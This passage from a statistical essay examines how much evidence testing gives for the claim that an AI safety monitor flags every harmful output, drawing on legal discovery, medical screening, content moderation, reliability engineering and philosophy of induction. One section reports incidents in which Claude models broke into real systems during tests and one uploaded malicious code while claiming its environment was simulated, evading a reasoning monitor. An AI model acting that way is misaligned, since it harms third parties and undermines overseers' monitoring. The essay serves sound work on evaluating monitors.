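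By the usual formula, those figures call for about 2,400 documents. The same number of unflagged outputs, all harmless, would favour the monitor claim by a combined ratio of only 1.02. The court was asking a different question. It observed that the rules of discovery require a reasonable inquiry, not perfection, so it needed to know whether the search had left behind a few per cent of relevant documents, not whether it had left behind any.

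Litigants often want something closer to an assurance that no important document was discarded. Roitblat (2020) traces many disputes over search methods to one side's fear that the other will miss something important. A single decisive letter among a million discarded documents would hardly affect the elusion rate, and a sample of 2,400 would almost certainly not contain it.

A search can also have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant and the search returns 500 of them and nothing else. The elusion rate is only about 0.5%, although the search missed half the relevant documents. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic discovery, warns that reviewing the null set alone can overestimate the share of relevant documents found. It recommends also sampling the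 documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant. If reviewers wrongly mark documents relevant, the search seems to have found more relevant documents than it did, and sampling the null set would not reveal the error.

### Verification bias in medical screening

Doctors often confirm a positive screening result with a biopsy or another definitive test, but they are reluctant to put people with a negative result through one. Researchers who evaluate the screening test using only patients who had the definitive test will overestimate the share of ill people it detects, an error known as verification bias.

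Suppose 10,000 people take a screening test and 1,000 of them are ill. The test is positive for 800 of the ill and 500 of the healthy. Doctors biopsy all 1,300 people who test positive and a random tenth of the 8,700 who test negative. Those 870 biopsies should reveal about 20 of the 200 cases that the test missed. Among the people biopsied, the test found 800 of about 820 ill people, or 98%, but among everyone screened it found 800 of 1,000, or 80%. If doctors had biopsied only people who tested positive, the test would have seemed to detect 100% of cases, however many it missed.

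Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that it uses the rate of illness among verified patients with each test result to estimate the rate among all patients with that result. Here 20 of 870 verified negatives were ill, so about 200 of all 8,700 negatives should be, which gives a detection rate of 800 in 1,000, the correct 80%. The method relies on doctors choosing patients for verification by the test result alone. If they also biopsied people with a negative result who looked unwell, those people would be more likely to be ill than the other negatives, and the simple correction would overstate the number of missed cases.

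The same reasoning applies to AI monitors. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used language models to scan transcripts of AI agents' work for signs that a test was flawed, such as an answer the agent could access. They aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They then weighted each transcript by the number it represented, so if readers checked 25 of 250 unflagged transcripts, each one counted as ten.

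With this weighting, the scanners' detection rates ranged from 93%, for one model looking for tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, to 17%, for another looking for broken tools. The intervals were wide (0 to 46% for the 17% estimate) because flaws were rare and one miss in a small sample represents many misses overall. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to estimate a detection rate, and calculated that if one transcript in ten had a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many.

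Their readers could see the scanners' output while grading this set. That probably helped them find obscure flaws, but it may also have made them less likely to notice flaws the scanners missed. Reviewers who check an unflagged output should ideally not know that the monitor passed it.

### Prevalence sampling in content moderation

Social media companies have a similar reason to check content their systems didn't flag. In 2021 Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user reported it. It added that this figure doesn't measure what the company misses, because it covers only the posts the company found. Facebook therefore preferred to measure prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. The company had explained in 2019 that it does this by having reviewers label a sample of the content people saw. Since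 the company has already removed much of what it caught, most violations in that sample are ones it missed or caught late.

Adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). For much rarer violations, Meta gives only an upper limit. It may have two people label the same item, with a third to break ties. Changes in labelling alone can change the result. The *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attribute increases in the measured prevalence of nudity, violence and bullying largely to better training and procedures for reviewers.

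*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest draws a daily sample that includes more suspicious content without excluding the rest. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from a safety model. A small constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. The prevalence estimate then weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so that over-sampled items don't inflate the result. Over a year of daily use, the risk scores raised the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

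Relying too heavily on the scores when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the scores nearly halved the width of the confidence interval, but using the fourth power of the score made the interval almost three times as wide as using the score itself. When low-scoring items are rarely sampled, the few that appear have very large weights and can change the estimate substantially.

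Labelling errors also badly distort the measurement of rare violations. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks one in 1,000 of the others as violations, about half of the reported violations are false. Among the monitor's unflagged outputs, at most one in 99,000 is harmful. In a sample of 297,000 of these outputs, the same labeller would report about 300 as harmful, whether or not the monitor had missed any.

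They therefore worry more about false detections than about overlooked violations when estimating prevalence, but overlooked violations are the greater risk when checking a claim of "never". A second reviewer can reread 300 suspected violations in a few days, but nobody rereads the outputs that the first reviewer passed. If a reviewer recognises only half of the violations, the sample needed for a ratio of 20 doubles from 297,000 to about 593,000. Mohl and colleagues allowed for such oversights in their planning. They assumed that human readers would catch 80% of flaws and that a scanner would catch half, so to rule out a flaw rate above 5%, they wanted about 75 clean transcripts checked by the readers and about 120 checked by the scanner.

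### What AI developers have checked

An output can be unflagged because the monitor judged it harmless or because no monitor ever read it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from The Next Web, describes an extreme case from a risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in August 2026. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges. The absence of flags was no evidence about any of those exchanges. Anthropic later had one of its models scan the retained logs, and staff read 62 conversations that the scan had marked as high-risk. The check was worth doing, but staff read only what the scan had flagged, so the conclusion about the other exchanges depends on the scan's miss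 rate.

Coverage can also be partial by design. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the site ai.rud.is, the same risk report puts the share of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors read at anywhere from 100% for some coding agents to 0.02% for miscellaneous traffic. After a further filter to remove false alarms, researchers read about 50 flagged cases a week. These reviews help to find and fix problems, but they cover only flagged outputs, so they can't find problems the monitors failed to flag.

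Sampling real traffic without regard to flags avoids this restriction but misses rare failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents for behaviour such as overselling success. A fault that affects one transcript in 100 would appear about 86 times in a sample of that size, but a fault that affects one in 10,000 would appear less than once on average.

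The largest search so far followed several incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for traces such as public web addresses picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

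Finding the four incidents again tested the search on known harmful cases. Against a suspected miss rate of 10%, four catches have a combined ratio of only 1.5, and the search's designers already knew what those incidents looked like. The conclusion about the remaining 472 million transcripts depends on the assumption that a similar incident would have left one of the traces the initial scan looked for. That is plausible for attacks over the internet, and reviewers could test it by reading a random sample of the transcripts the scan didn't flag.

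Anthropic also ran its newer monitors on the known incidents. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact caught all but one. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious code to a public software library while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and concluded that nobody was being harmed. This one known harmful case was enough to refute the claim that these monitors flag every such incident.

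## What a run of passed tests without a failure shows

A single miss refutes the claim that a monitor flags every harmful output. If the tests find no misses, the evidence is a run of passes, often thousands long. Suppose a model has the same probability θ of failing on every use. It then passes one test with probability 1 − θ, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − θ)^n. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, but only about a 0.005% chance of passing 10,000. The same formula applies to a monitor if each test is a known harmful output and θ is the miss rate.

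A clean run counts against any failure rate that would have made it improbable. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves open, statisticians usually set its probability to 5% and solve for θ:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because any higher rate would have given it less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 10,000 passes, the bound is 0.0003. If people use the model a million times a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean an average of 300 failures a day.

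Requiring 99% confidence raises the bound to 4.6/n. Nazeri and colleagues calculated a two-sided version of this bound, with both a lower and an upper limit, for a model's answers to one fixed prompt. For a clean run, the upper limit is 3.7/n at 95% confidence and 5.3/n at 99%. The lower limit is always zero, because a clean run can't rule out that the model never fails.

### How many passes "not once" requires

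If a model fails each use with probability θ, the probability that it gets through N uses without failing is (1 − θ)^N. This is at least 95% only if θ is below about 0.051/N. After n passes without a failure, the upper bound on θ is 3/n, so a developer needs about 58N passes to bring the bound down to that level. For one day with a million uses, that is 58 million passes.

An older method gives a smaller number. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace began by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable. Statisticians call such a set of starting probabilities a prior, and this one a uniform prior. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n passes in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + N passes is 1/(n + N + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that N further uses will all go well after n passes:

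(n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

After n passes without a failure, the probability that a single further use also passes is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The probability that N further uses all pass reaches 95% when n is about 19N, so the day with a million uses now requires about 19 million passes.

The figure of 58N is higher because it is based on the highest failure rate that the passes don't rule out, and requires that even a model with that rate have a 95% chance of getting through N uses without a failure. Laplace's calculation averages over the possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the passes better. After n passes the average is about 1/n, a third of the upper bound, so a third as many passes are enough. But a developer who stops at 19N passes has not ruled out a rate at which the model would have only an 85% chance of getting through N uses. The saving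 also depends on the uniform prior, which a regulator may not accept.

Under Laplace's rule, a model that has passed a run of tests without a failure has only about a one-half chance of passing the same number again without one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same result for programs that run continuously. If an observer has no other information, t hours without a failure give even odds of another t hours without one. They add that Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within a factor of ten, unless the Bayesian starts with extremely strong beliefs.

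People often know more than how many times something has happened. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) describe Laplace's own example, in which the sun had risen 1,826,213 times and his rule gave a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that it would not rise the next day. Laplace immediately added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident that it would. Critics overlooked this caveat and mocked the rule for giving a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance.

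### Why a smooth prior keeps "never" at zero

For any fixed number of passes, the probability under Laplace's rule that the next N tests will all pass falls towards zero as N grows. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan calculated that if 100 examined instances all agree, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all agreeing too. If "never" means "not once, however many times people use the model", the rule gives the claim a probability of zero, even after a million passed tests.

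The cause is the uniform prior, which gives the rates between 0 and 0.001 a total probability of 0.1%, and the rates between 0 and 0.000001 a total of 0.0001%. The single value θ = 0 has no width, so its probability is exactly zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise odds that start at zero. The same happens with every prior that spreads its probability smoothly over the possible rates, however strongly it favours low ones. As Rathmanner and Hutter point out, someone with such a prior who saw a million ravens, all of them black, would still be certain that not all ravens are black.

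Limiting the claim to a finite number of cases helps very little. In 1918 the British philosopher C. D. Broad considered a class of M things, of which someone has examined n and found them all alike. If every possible composition of the class is equally probable, the chance that the whole class is alike is (n + 1)/(M + 1). A model that passes 1,000 tests, out of a million uses in all, would have about a 0.1% chance of a perfect record over the million. Broad was not the first to find this, but according to Zabell (1989) people saw it as a serious setback for Laplace's attempt to justify induction by probability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) quotes a later recollection by the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, who called the result "preposterous" because it meant that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple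 trees would always bear apples.

Carnap's inductive logic had the same defect, although he did not start from a prior over rates. In his system, the probability that the next case is of a certain type depends only on how many cases have been seen and how many were of that type. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain that this rule amounts to adopting a smooth prior. In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka and other philosophers let the probability also depend on how many different types had appeared so far. A universal claim then keeps some probability as long as every case is of one type, and loses it when a second type appears. Zabell, in *Confirming universal generalizations*, later found a smaller change to Carnap's system whose only effect is to let universal claims gain support.

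### Giving "never" a starting probability

In *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability* (1919), Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys distinguished general laws that allow a few exceptions from those that allow none. When people say that all crows are black, they usually mean that very few are not, since everyone has heard of albinos, and a large sample can support that. But they argued that experience alone can't make a law without exceptions reasonably probable, and that "some further datum is required".

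In their example of such a datum, we already know that either every case has one property or every case has another, so a single case can settle which. For instance, an operator may know that a filter runs on either all of a model's outputs or none of them. If the filter deletes one test string, the operator can conclude that it runs on all of them.

Such knowledge is rare, and in 1921 Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed a more general solution, which was to give the law itself a positive starting probability that does not shrink as the number of cases grows. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published a formula for this in 1932. Let k be the starting probability that θ is exactly zero, and let A be the average chance of n passes if it is not. After n passes, the probability that θ is zero is

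k / [k + (1 − k)A]

Suppose a tester starts with a 1% probability that a model never fails, then sees it pass 10,000 tests. The updated probability depends almost entirely on the failure rate the tester expects from a model that does sometimes fail.

| Failure rate if "never" is false | Chance of 10,000 passes at that rate | Probability of "never" after 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any rate from 0 to 1, all equally probable | 0.01% | 99.0% |
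| One in 1,000 | 0.005% | 99.6% |
| One in 10,000 | 37% | 2.7% |
| One in 100,000 | 90% | 1.10% |
| One in a million | 99% | 1.01% |

If a tester starts out nearly certain that the model sometimes fails, and spreads that probability evenly over all possible failure rates, 10,000 passes without a failure make the tester nearly certain that the model never fails. If the tester instead puts that probability on a failure rate of one in a million uses, the same 10,000 passes barely change the tester's belief, because a model with that failure rate would almost certainly have passed too.

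The result in the last row can also arise when the remaining probability is spread over many failure rates. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider smooth priors that favour low failure rates, for which the likelihood ratio after n passes is 1 + n/α and the average failure rate is 1/(α + 1). If that average is one in a million, the ratio after 10,000 passes is 1.01, which again raises the probability of "never" from 1% to 1.01%.

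A run of n passes is therefore good evidence against failure rates well above 1/n and almost no evidence against rates well below it. This is easy to miss with a uniform prior, which assigns a total probability of only 1 in 10,000 to all rates below 1 in 10,000. Few developers could honestly adopt that prior for a model they have spent months training not to produce X. They would expect any remaining failures to be rare, so the better they think the training was, the less a given number of passes should move them from "rarely" to "never". To raise their confidence in "never" from 1% to 99%, they need about 9.2 million passes if the alternative is a failure rate of one in a million, and 9.2 billion if it is one in a billion.

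Forecasts also depend heavily on the prior. After 10,000 passes, Laplace's rule gives a 1% chance that the next million uses will all be free of failures. Someone who began with a 50% probability that the model never fails, and spread the other 50% evenly over all possible failure rates, would put that chance at 99.99%.

Rathmanner and Hutter compare two solutions to the zero-probability problem. The first is to replace exact universal claims with "soft" ones, such as the claim that at least 99.99% of ravens are black. A smooth prior gives soft claims a positive probability, and observing enough black ravens can bring it close to 1. Rathmanner and Hutter find this unsatisfactory, because sentences such as "all ravens are black" would then have zero probability or be excluded from the language. They prefer the second solution, which is to give the exact claim a positive probability. They then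 have to explain why 100% deserves special treatment over values such as 50% or 1/π. Their answer is a prior devised by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which gives some probability to every value that a program can compute, and more to simpler values.

Soft hypotheses seem less objectionable for safety claims. A developer often needs only the claim that θ is below one in a million, which is a soft hypothesis. That claim is also more realistic for a language model with ordinary sampling, whose failure rate is rarely exactly zero. A positive probability for θ = 0 makes more sense for a hard filter, or for a monitor that always treats the same output in the same way. Even with Solomonoff's prior, a short test would not be enough. One in a million and one in a billion are both simple numbers, so the prior would give each some probability, and 10,000 passes would hardly reduce it.

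Even a failure rate of zero is weaker than "never" if "rate" means the share of failures in the long run. Broad (1944), in *Hr. Von Wright on the Logic of Induction (III.)*, distinguished "100% in the long run" from "every case". A model that failed on every prime-numbered use would fail infinitely often, yet its long-run failure rate would be zero, because the proportion of primes falls towards zero. If θ is instead the probability of failure on each use, and is the same every time, then a θ of zero means that even an endless series of uses has no chance of a failure.

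### What the arithmetic assumes about the tests

All these calculations treat the tests as independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 100 requests, each in 100 different wordings, and the model passes or fails all wordings of a request together. The tester has only 100 independent results, so the upper bound is 3%, not 0.03%. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to a prompt, so repeating one prompt 10,000 times amounts to one test. With random sampling, repetitions of one prompt can be independent, but they put an upper bound on the failure rate for that prompt only.

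The tests must also be random draws from the uses that the claim covers. If the tests leave out kinds of use that make up a share w of real uses, the model could fail on all of them, and the upper bound becomes roughly w + 3/n. When w is 1%, no number of passes can bring the bound below 1%, which is 10,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs, and that the same operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another. The model's settings matter as well as the prompts. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to the same prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful answers at 0.7 but four at 1.0, so the passes at 0.7 put no limit on the failure rate at 1.0.

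A run of passes is also evidence about only the version of the system that was tested. If a model fails its 6,000th test and the developer retrains it, the 5,999 earlier passes are results for a different model. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about software repairs. A bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and they see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. If the developer retrains on the failed prompts and repeats the test until every prompt passes, the prompts are also no longer a random sample, because the model has been trained on the ones it failed.

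Finally, somebody or something has to notice the failures. If a grader catches a share s of them, the tester sees failures at a rate of sθ. The clean run limits that visible rate to 3/n, so the bound on the true failure rate is

θ ≤ 3/(ns)

If a grader catches only half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. After 10,000 apparent passes it is 0.0006, or up to 600 failures a day at a million uses a day. This correction requires a reliable estimate of s, the share of failures the grader catches, and graders may catch some kinds of failure much more often than others. A 5% chance that the grader can't recognise the unwanted output at all limits the likelihood ratio for "never" to 20, just as a gap in the test set would.

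### What engineers found for life-critical software

Software engineers ran into these limits decades before anyone tested large language models. Standards for civil aircraft call for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

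Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a requirement that a system have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system with exactly that chance fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is about 1.1 million years for one copy or 114 years for 10,000 copies running side by side. To support the requirement with 95% confidence, engineers would need to run the test for about three times as long without a failure.

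Testers of language models can save time by running many copies at once, and they need not wait for real users. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, in which a system receives one input a month but each input takes a tenth of a second to test, so the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Testers can also support the claim "not once" for a model with few uses, since 1,000 uses require only about 58,000 passes. But Butler and Finelli warn that somebody must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

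Repairing faults as they are found does not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini examined the test records of a military-style command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults tend to take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer who has repaired every fault found so far should expect any that remain to be of this rare kind, as in the bottom row of the table above.

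Another idea is to combine several imperfect systems. If two monitors each missed at most 0.03% of harmful outputs, and their misses were independent, at most about one harmful output in 11 million would get past both. Engineers tried this with programs that separate teams had written for the same task. Littlewood and Strigini report that it made systems more reliable, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose that two monitors each catch all of the easy 99% of harmful outputs and half of the hard 1%. Each misses 0.5% overall, so independence would predict that 0.0025% get past both. Even if their misses are independent within the hard group, 0.25% get past both, a hundred times as many.

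When testing cannot provide enough confidence, the rest has to come from elsewhere. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. To get those odds, the assessor must essentially believe already that the system will last that long. A developer's record helps only modestly. If five earlier systems built with the same methods all met their targets, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 6/7 that the next one will, assuming it resembles them. Proofs can contain errors, and they cover a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Combining a good record with a long run without failures helps, but not dramatically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical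 testing for the most critical software, yet recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Reliability engineers have since developed conservative Bayesian methods, in which the assessor doesn't have to defend a complete prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as a starting probability that the system never fails, and then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them. For the developer who began with a 50% probability of "never" and saw 10,000 passes, a uniform prior for the other 50% gave a 99.99% chance that the next million uses would all go well. The least favourable prior instead puts that 50% on a failure rate of about one in 190,000. A model with that rate has a 95% chance of passing the 10,000 tests but is almost certain to fail within the next million uses, so the chance of a million clean uses drops to 52%.

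The guarantee is more useful for shorter periods. With the same 50% prior and the same passes, the chance of another 10,000 clean uses is at least 83%, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. If the developer could justify starting at 82%, that chance would be at least 95%. Laplace's rule gives 95% only after about 190,000 passes.

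## Tests aimed at where failures are likely

After 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, a tester still can't tell a model that never produces X from one that produces it once in a million uses. The tester can run far more tests or choose tests that a faulty model would probably fail. For example, a thousand attempts by chemists to extract instructions for making a nerve agent could show a good deal about whether a model gives them out, while a thousand requests for recipes show almost nothing.

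### Popper's corroboration

Karl Popper built his account of evidence on this difference. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) agreed with Hempel that if every instance supports a claim, then black ravens and red shoes support "all swans are white". Hempel accepted this consequence, while Popper concluded that instances are so easy to find that they don't matter. He added that a white swan fits "all swans are white" and "90% of swans are white" equally well, although the two claims contradict each other.

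For Popper, an observation supports a theory only if it comes from a genuine attempt to refute the theory. Suppose we have good reason to think that a bird on a pond is a black swan. If we look closely and find that it is a white swan or a black cormorant, this may support "all swans are white", because we expected a counterexample and didn't get one. Similarly, a reviewer can test the claim that the monitor flags every harmful output by investigating an output that appears to be both harmful and unflagged. If the output turns out to be harmless, or the monitor did flag it, the claim has survived a real test. The same harmless output would not have supported the claim if the reviewer had picked it because it looked harmless.

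Popper called this kind of support corroboration and insisted that it isn't a probability. A theory that rules out more can fail in more ways, so it is less probable but easier to test. "The monitor flags every harmful output in any language" can't be more probable than "the monitor flags every harmful English output", since the first claim entails the second. But after the monitor passes hard tests in fifty languages, the broader claim is better tested. Popper also thought that every universal law, even a well-tested one, has a probability of zero. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he proposed that we assess which tests a hypothesis has withstood instead of discussing its probability.

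This is good advice about which tests to run, but someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how likely a failure is. Popper's requirement that the attempt be genuine is also hard to apply, because a team can try sincerely to break a model and still lack the skill to do so.

### Mayo's severity

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, judges a test by its capability rather than by the sincerity of the testers. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. She calls this probability the severity of the test. It describes how the method performs, not how probable the claim is.

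*Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (Mayo, 2018) quotes a similar rule from the committees that investigated Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who had published invented data. Under this rule, facts that might refute a hypothesis must have at least as good a chance of emerging as facts that confirm it. A developer breaks the rule by testing a monitor only on the kinds of harm it was built to catch.

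If a model passes all of 10,000 random tests, we can use Mayo's definition to work out how severely they tested the claim that its failure rate is below some figure. The severity is the probability that a model with exactly that failure rate would have failed at least one of the tests. A model with a higher rate would have been more likely to fail.

| Claim | Severity after 10,000 passes |
|---|---|
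| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% |
| Failure rate below 3 in 10,000 | 95% |
| Failure rate below 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| Failure rate below 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| Failure rate below 1 in a million | 1% |
| Failure rate exactly zero | 0 |

The second row restates the 3/n bound. The last row is zero because "never" would be false even if the failure rate were one in a trillion, and the tests had practically no chance of detecting a rate that low. "Never" therefore doesn't pass any finite run of random tests with any severity, however long the run is.

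### The Bayesian reading

Severity has a simple counterpart in Bayes' rule. Suppose a system either has a certain fault or doesn't, and a search for the fault would find it with probability s if it exists. The search never reports a fault that isn't there. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio for "there is no fault" is

1 / (1 − s)

If a search would find an existing fault 80% of the time, it is five times as likely to find nothing when there is no fault as when there is one. If the tester began with even odds, finding nothing raises the probability that there is no fault from 50% to 83%.

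| Chance of finding an existing fault | Likelihood ratio if the search finds nothing | From a starting probability of 50% | From a starting probability of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 56% | 12% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 80% | 5 | 83% | 36% |
| 95% | 20 | 95% | 69% |
| 99% | 100 | 99% | 92% |

A second search helps only if it could find something the first one missed. If each search misses an existing fault 20% of the time purely by chance, two searches that find nothing have a ratio of 25, and the probability rises to 96%. But if the 20% comes entirely from a blind spot, like the test set that contained no threats in Surzhyk, a second search will repeat the first one's result, and the probability stays at 83% even after a hundred repetitions. If half of the 20% comes from a blind spot and half from chance, repetition can raise the ratio to at most 10, and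 the probability to 91%.

Passing a test can also support a claim more strongly when the claim makes specific predictions. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) compares two hypotheses about the success rates of two medical treatments. The vague hypothesis is that treatment A succeeds less than half the time and treatment B more than half. The specific one puts A between 20% and 30% and B between 70% and 80%. The paper weighs each hypothesis against a model in which all success rates are equally probable. If a quarter of A's patients and three quarters of B's recover, the specific hypothesis has a ratio of 4.37 with only four patients per treatment, while the vague one reaches only 3.89 with twenty per treatment. The claim that a monitor flags every harmful output is as specific as possible about harmful test cases, because it allows only a perfect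 score.

### Where the two schools disagree

Once the data have been collected, the Bayesian ratio depends only on how probable those data were under the competing hypotheses. This follows from the likelihood principle, which holds that these probabilities contain all the evidence the data provide. Mayo thinks that other results the testers might have found and reported also matter.

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on twenty kinds of harm, with 29 harmful outputs of each kind, and advertises the one kind with a perfect score. If the monitor misses 10% of every kind, it has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on any particular kind, and a 62% chance of at least one perfect score among the twenty. A perfect score on a particular kind is about 21 times as likely if the monitor never misses that kind as it is if the monitor misses 10%, so the likelihood ratio favours "the monitor never misses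 this kind". Mayo would deny that the advertised score is good evidence for this claim, because the developer's procedure would probably have produced a perfect score to advertise even if the monitor missed 10% of every kind.

A Bayesian can answer that the other nineteen results are evidence too, and that they should lower anyone's starting confidence that the monitor is perfect. Mayo replies to such arguments that the problem is the test's ability to expose errors, not how believable the claim was beforehand. Van Dongen and colleagues agree that severity matters, but as a consideration in designing experiments. They say testers should choose an experiment that is likely to produce strong evidence and unlikely to mislead, but accept that the ratio afterwards is the same however severe the test was. On either view, the developer should publish all twenty results, and a regulator who sees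 only the best one can't assess the evidence properly.

Philosophers also disagree about which alternatives a claim should be compared with. Van Dongen and colleagues argue that the comparison must always be with a specific alternative. A single white swan is enough to prefer "90% of swans are white" to "all swans are black", but it is weak evidence against "fewer than 80% are white". Mayo objects that a claim can fit the data better than a weak alternative without having been tested much. If a monitor flags one harmful output, the likelihood ratio for "it flags every harmful output" over "it is switched off" is infinite, yet the monitor could still miss half of all harmful outputs. Mayo wants the alternatives to cover every way the claim could be false. Bayesians can do that too, but then they have to assign a prior probability to each alternative.

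These starting probabilities cause the sharpest disagreement about "never". A tester who gives a failure rate of exactly zero a 1% starting probability, and spreads the rest evenly over all other rates, will be 99% sure that the rate is zero after 10,000 passes with no failures. Mayo criticises such starting probabilities because they allow strong evidence for an exact value even when the tests would probably have missed small departures from it. According to Mayo, van Dongen and colleagues object that her approach never finds strong evidence for a universal theory. She accepts this because she thinks statistical tests should probe particular errors one at a time. Her caution seems right for safety claims, since the 99% depends on spreading the remaining probability evenly.

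Severe testers also need some limits on the alternatives. A sceptic could always suggest that a monitor misses exactly the outputs that nobody will ever test. Mayo (2021) calls a rival hypothesis "rigged" if it is defined to fit the results of every test the claim passes. She rejects the objection because it would apply equally to every true claim, so nothing could ever be well tested. But some rivals that would survive a given set of tests are ordinary possibilities, such as that the monitor fails in one language or that the model recognises tests. Testers can look for those by other means.

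### The ravens without prior probabilities

Pawitan (2022), in *A nonBayesian view of Hempel's paradox of the ravens*, differs from Mayo in keeping the likelihood principle and from the Bayesians in using no starting probabilities. He replaces ravens with people and asks whether an unvaccinated young person is evidence that all old people are vaccinated, which he says depends on how that person was found. If we read "harmful" for "old" and "flagged" for "vaccinated", his results apply to a harmless output that the monitor did not flag. He agrees with the Bayesians that the output is no evidence for the monitor claim if a tester drew it from known harmless outputs, but supports the claim if the tester drew it from the unflagged ones. If the tester drew it from all traffic, however, he counts it as evidence only if the tester already knows what share of the traffic is harmful and what share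 is flagged.

The probability of drawing a harmless unflagged output is the share of such outputs in the traffic. Drawing one is therefore evidence that this share is large, but not evidence about what proportion of harmful outputs are caught. Even 10,000 such draws in a row would be evidence only that harmful outputs are rare. But suppose the tester already knows that 50% of outputs are harmful and 60% are flagged, so that 40% are unflagged. If all of that 40% is harmless, no harmful output is missed, so evidence that the harmless unflagged share is larger is also evidence for the claim.

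A Bayesian who doesn't know the two shares can assign probabilities to them and still get a likelihood ratio. Pawitan objects that the supposed evidence then comes from the prior. He notes that Good wrote in 1960 that a non-black non-raven gives support even when the shares are unknown, and that Good corrected this in 1961. Auditors can avoid the dispute by sampling only unflagged outputs. If the 297,000 draws are all harmless, the likelihood ratio against a miss rate of one in ten is 20 and the severity is 95%, so both schools would consider this a serious test.

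### Asking the same question 10,000 times

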